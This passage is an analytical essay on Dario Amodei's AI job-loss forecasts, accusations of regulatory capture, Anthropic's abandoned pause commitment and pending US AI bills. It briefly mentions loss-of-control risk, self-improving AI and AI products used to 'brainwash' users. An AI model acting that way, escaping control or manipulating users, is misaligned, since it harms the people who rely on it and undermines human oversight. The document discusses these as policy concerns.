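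Young people in exposed jobs are probably the closest available match for Amodei's "entry-level white-collar jobs," and their employment has fallen 11% in three and a half years, far less than the half in his forecast. If AI caused all of that decline and the shortfall keeps growing at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei would object that AI's progress isn't linear. Still, for his forecast to come true, job losses would have to speed up considerably and spread beyond the young, who make up less than a tenth of the study's workers.

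### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei's January essay was as gloomy as the original forecast. He wrote that AI would displace less skilled people first, then more skilled ones, and might create a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or earn very low wages.

On May 5 he sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic press briefing on financial services in New York, on stage with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon, he brought up the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when steam engines needed less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal, because steam power had become cheap enough to use for more things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applied the same logic to lawyers. If AI makes each lawyer ten times as productive, legal work becomes cheaper, people buy more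 of it, and there may be at least as many lawyers as before.

The result depends on how much more people buy. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, demand has to grow tenfold to keep every lawyer employed. Even if it grows fivefold, half of them are no longer needed.

Amodei combined this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a system's slowest part limits its speed. If AI does 90% of a job in almost no time, the person doing the remaining 10% can finish ten times as many jobs, and that 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do." He immediately added that AI was moving faster than previous technologies and might cause "this big disruption." The Jevons effect takes time because customers have to discover the cheaper service and workers have to retrain.

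Amodei did not admit to having been wrong, though Rogelberg took the remark that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did make such an admission, saying he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to eliminate more entry-level jobs by then. Amodei told Chang on April 30, five days before the New York event, that his concern was of "the same order" as before, although Bloomberg didn't publish the interview until June. He treated the 90% stage as a "hump." People become more productive while AI does most of a job, he said, but eventually its share "gets close to 100%." He already saw signs of this at Anthropic, where AI wrote almost all the code and might no longer be making some engineers more productive.

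So the May remark was probably a change of emphasis more than a change of mind. One explanation is that unemployment had barely moved in a year, and a forecaster who ignored that would deserve less trust. The other is that the change suited Anthropic commercially. The company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1 trillion, and Lichtenberg noted that it was also in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. A press briefing on financial services, with the head of a large bank on stage, is also a convenient place to say that AI will make staff more productive.

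Commercial interest does not easily explain what Amodei said next. In June, with the share sale still ahead, he said that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He had also suggested to Axios a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, while admitting that this was not in his economic interest. Reason had attributed his alarm to self-interest, and The Decoder hinted at the same motive when he sounded calmer, noting that the change came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs." Self-interest could explain both the warning and the reassurance, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

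## Whether unelected company leaders should decide

Near the end of the segment, Amodei told Cooper he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and a few people. According to Rogelberg, Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Amodei treats this as an argument for government regulation. AI companies decide which models to release and with what safeguards, and their choices affect almost everyone, including people who never use AI. Voters can't remove the people who make those choices. Without a federal law on safety testing, it was largely up to the companies, as CBS News put it, "to police themselves." Amodei told Cooper that he had "always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation."

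"Always" slightly overstates Amodei's record. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he thought early laws might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In 2025 he mostly wanted transparency. That June he argued in The New York Times against a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. He asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

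### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Sacks also argued that state laws would create a "patchwork" that stifles innovation and could cause the United States to lose its AI race with China, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country."

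Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more worried that regulation would wipe out open-source models, which anyone can download and run. After Anthropic disclosed the China-linked hacking campaign, he wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to bring that about. Meta had released its main models for anyone to download, so it had a stake in the argument too.

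Reason's version is harder to dismiss because regulation could protect Anthropic from competition even if the company's call for it is sincere. Complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a big one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $7 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Reason argued that such hurdles "effectively close the market off to entrants" who can't afford them.

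Anthropic's defenders mostly vouched for its sincerity. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called it "one of the good guys," though his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, drew on long experience of corporate spin to judge that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it" and that their dispute with the White House was a real philosophical one. Reason's objection would still stand even if he is right, as he may well be.

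Amodei himself replied more directly in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us."

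The thresholds in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly support Amodei, because the main requirements fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his statement, 14 times the threshold. He slightly overstated the exemption, because SB 53 also makes smaller developers report critical incidents if they train models on a very large scale, but few startups do that.

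Anthropic may still gain from such rules. It had had a public safety policy since 2023, so SB 53 made its rivals do what it was already doing. That might help explain why, as Nolan reported, it was the only major AI lab to back the bill. But if the rules simply protected rich companies, the other rich companies should have wanted them too.

A revenue threshold doesn't resolve LeCun's complaint about open models. Large companies that can afford the paperwork build many of the best ones. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back, so a rule requiring developers to prevent misuse could be impossible for them to meet, whatever their revenue.

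SB 53 and RAISE hardly raise this problem because they mainly require disclosure, but the rules Amodei now wants could. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposed mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under the proposal, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft, the government could block a model's release. An open model and a closed one might contain the same dangerous biological knowledge, but the closed one could pass because its developer filters requests and bans suspicious users. Anyone can remove such filters from an open model.

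In July Amodei denied ever having sought a ban on open models. US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models, and Amodei opposed the idea in a post published by Anthropic, saying it "would protect US AI companies from competition" without stopping criminals. He wanted the same tests for open and closed models, and said the results should determine whether open ones are riskier. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign an open letter, led by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

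A company seeking regulatory capture would have had good reason to support the ban on Chinese models, so Amodei's opposition to it is evidence against the charge. LeCun's worry still applies in a narrower form, because a strict enough test could keep the most capable open models off the market without a ban. That would be reasonable if the models were that dangerous, but Amodei admits that nobody has settled whether they are.

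Warnings about AI have also lost Anthropic business, so they were risky if they were meant as a sales strategy. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, and critics said Anthropic had helped bring the ban on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 of every 1,000 words in statements by Anthropic and Amodei that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

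### Why build what you fear?

Other critics take Amodei's fears at face value and ask why he keeps building AI. In a New York Times article excerpted in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop at once and lobby to make their rivals stop. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to attract investors and engineers or to hold back competitors. Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" and considers it monstrous either way. He compares it to Ford warning that its trucks might burst into flames while insisting that it couldn't slow down.

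Anthropic replies that stopping alone wouldn't help. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Newport's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a company believes both that the danger is real and that its own withdrawal would make things worse. Ford isn't in that position, because it could end the danger from its trucks by no longer making them.

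But the reply rests on a guess about the other companies. If Anthropic withdrew, the race would lose a careful competitor, but Anthropic's new models would also stop pushing the others to hurry. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and any AI company can say that its rivals are worse. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks Anthropic's example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI."

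Anthropic has lobbied for rules, as Newport asks, but it hasn't stopped building AI. In February 2026 it said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation and opposes groups funded by OpenAI's investors.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The first version of its policy, in 2023, had included that commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone," in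 an interview that Futurism quoted.

Version 3.0 of the policy kept narrower commitments. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and couldn't show that the catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it thought the lead lasted. It would also delay if all its leading competitors had strong safeguards that it hadn't matched. It promised no delay in a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic itself would judge which situation it was in. When it gave up the earlier promise, it said that the case it feared, in which a lone pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen."

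Semafor reported that a board member had described the old approach as tying themselves "to the mast," which people do because they expect to be tempted later. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. Without a law, such promises are among the few limits on what unelected executives can do, and Anthropic's decision showed how easily a company can remove them. Kaplan's reasoning is also a good argument for a law, since a law would bind his competitors too.

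Anthropic's draft AI law disappointed many people who wanted such a law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no license. In June Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models with "unacceptable risks" and that any private evaluators should need its authorization. Giving courts a role fits his wish to prevent political favoritism, but the lack of a licensing requirement is harder to explain. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise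 enough" and said it would rewrite it.

A month later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organizers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do.

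In *When AI Builds Itself*, the report that provoked Newport's article, Anthropic had already answered the charge that it was racing. By Newport's account, the company favored slowing down "if it were possible" but saw no choice except to continue while the "least cautious" developers did. Anthropic gave the same argument for dropping its pause commitment, and that argument depends on the same guess about its rivals.

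### Would elected officials decide better?

Some people reject the idea behind Cooper's question. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drew 73 comments. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is useful for its arguments but not as a measure of public opinion. One commenter asked whether Amodei would prefer "our Elected non-tech elites making the big decisions" and thought legislators should wait for specific harms before acting. Others said politicians serve their donors. One concluded that corporate control might be "the least bad choice."

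These doubts are mostly about competence, but Cooper was asking about accountability. Voters can remove a senator over AI, however little the senator knows about it, but they can't remove Amodei. Lawmakers also don't need to evaluate models themselves. Congress gave the job of inspecting aircraft to an agency with engineers, and Amodei wants a similar arrangement for AI.

Amodei accepts part of the objection. In his June essay he wrote that regulators often lack the information they need, and that a rigid list of safety requirements can easily make a company spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own policy. He also worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." He would therefore limit the government's power to block models to the four dangers on his list.

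That June's restrictions on Anthropic's models gave the skeptics a real example. The title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* sums up one complaint, that officials had no established procedure to follow. But that is a reason to write one, and leaving the decision with Anthropic would not provide it.

### What Amodei has said since the broadcast

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He wrote that the companies control data centers and the most capable models, and could use their products to "brainwash" their users. He thought their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny," according to Axios. He and his co-founders also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they would still be in charge of the company.

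He sounded milder in February, when he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Amodei and his colleagues chose to leave OpenAI and start a rival, though luck may explain how fast Anthropic grew. He also said that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest," a month after telling Fortune that businesses value trust and reliability.

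Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, may limit Amodei's power. But the public doesn't elect its trustees either.

Pressure grew in September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." Axios reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. Members of Congress from both parties called for rules, including Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues vocally for beating China in the AI race.

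Days later, in the CBS interview where he called for a slowdown, Amodei urged his competitors to accept outside evaluators, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026). A joint agreement would address his objection to pausing alone, but a company can abandon a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its own pledge.

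### Federal proposals in December 2026

By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to Amodei's comparison with aircraft. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, making developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and letting the government require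 limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if that happened in January. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of progress would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," which would be before those measures applied.
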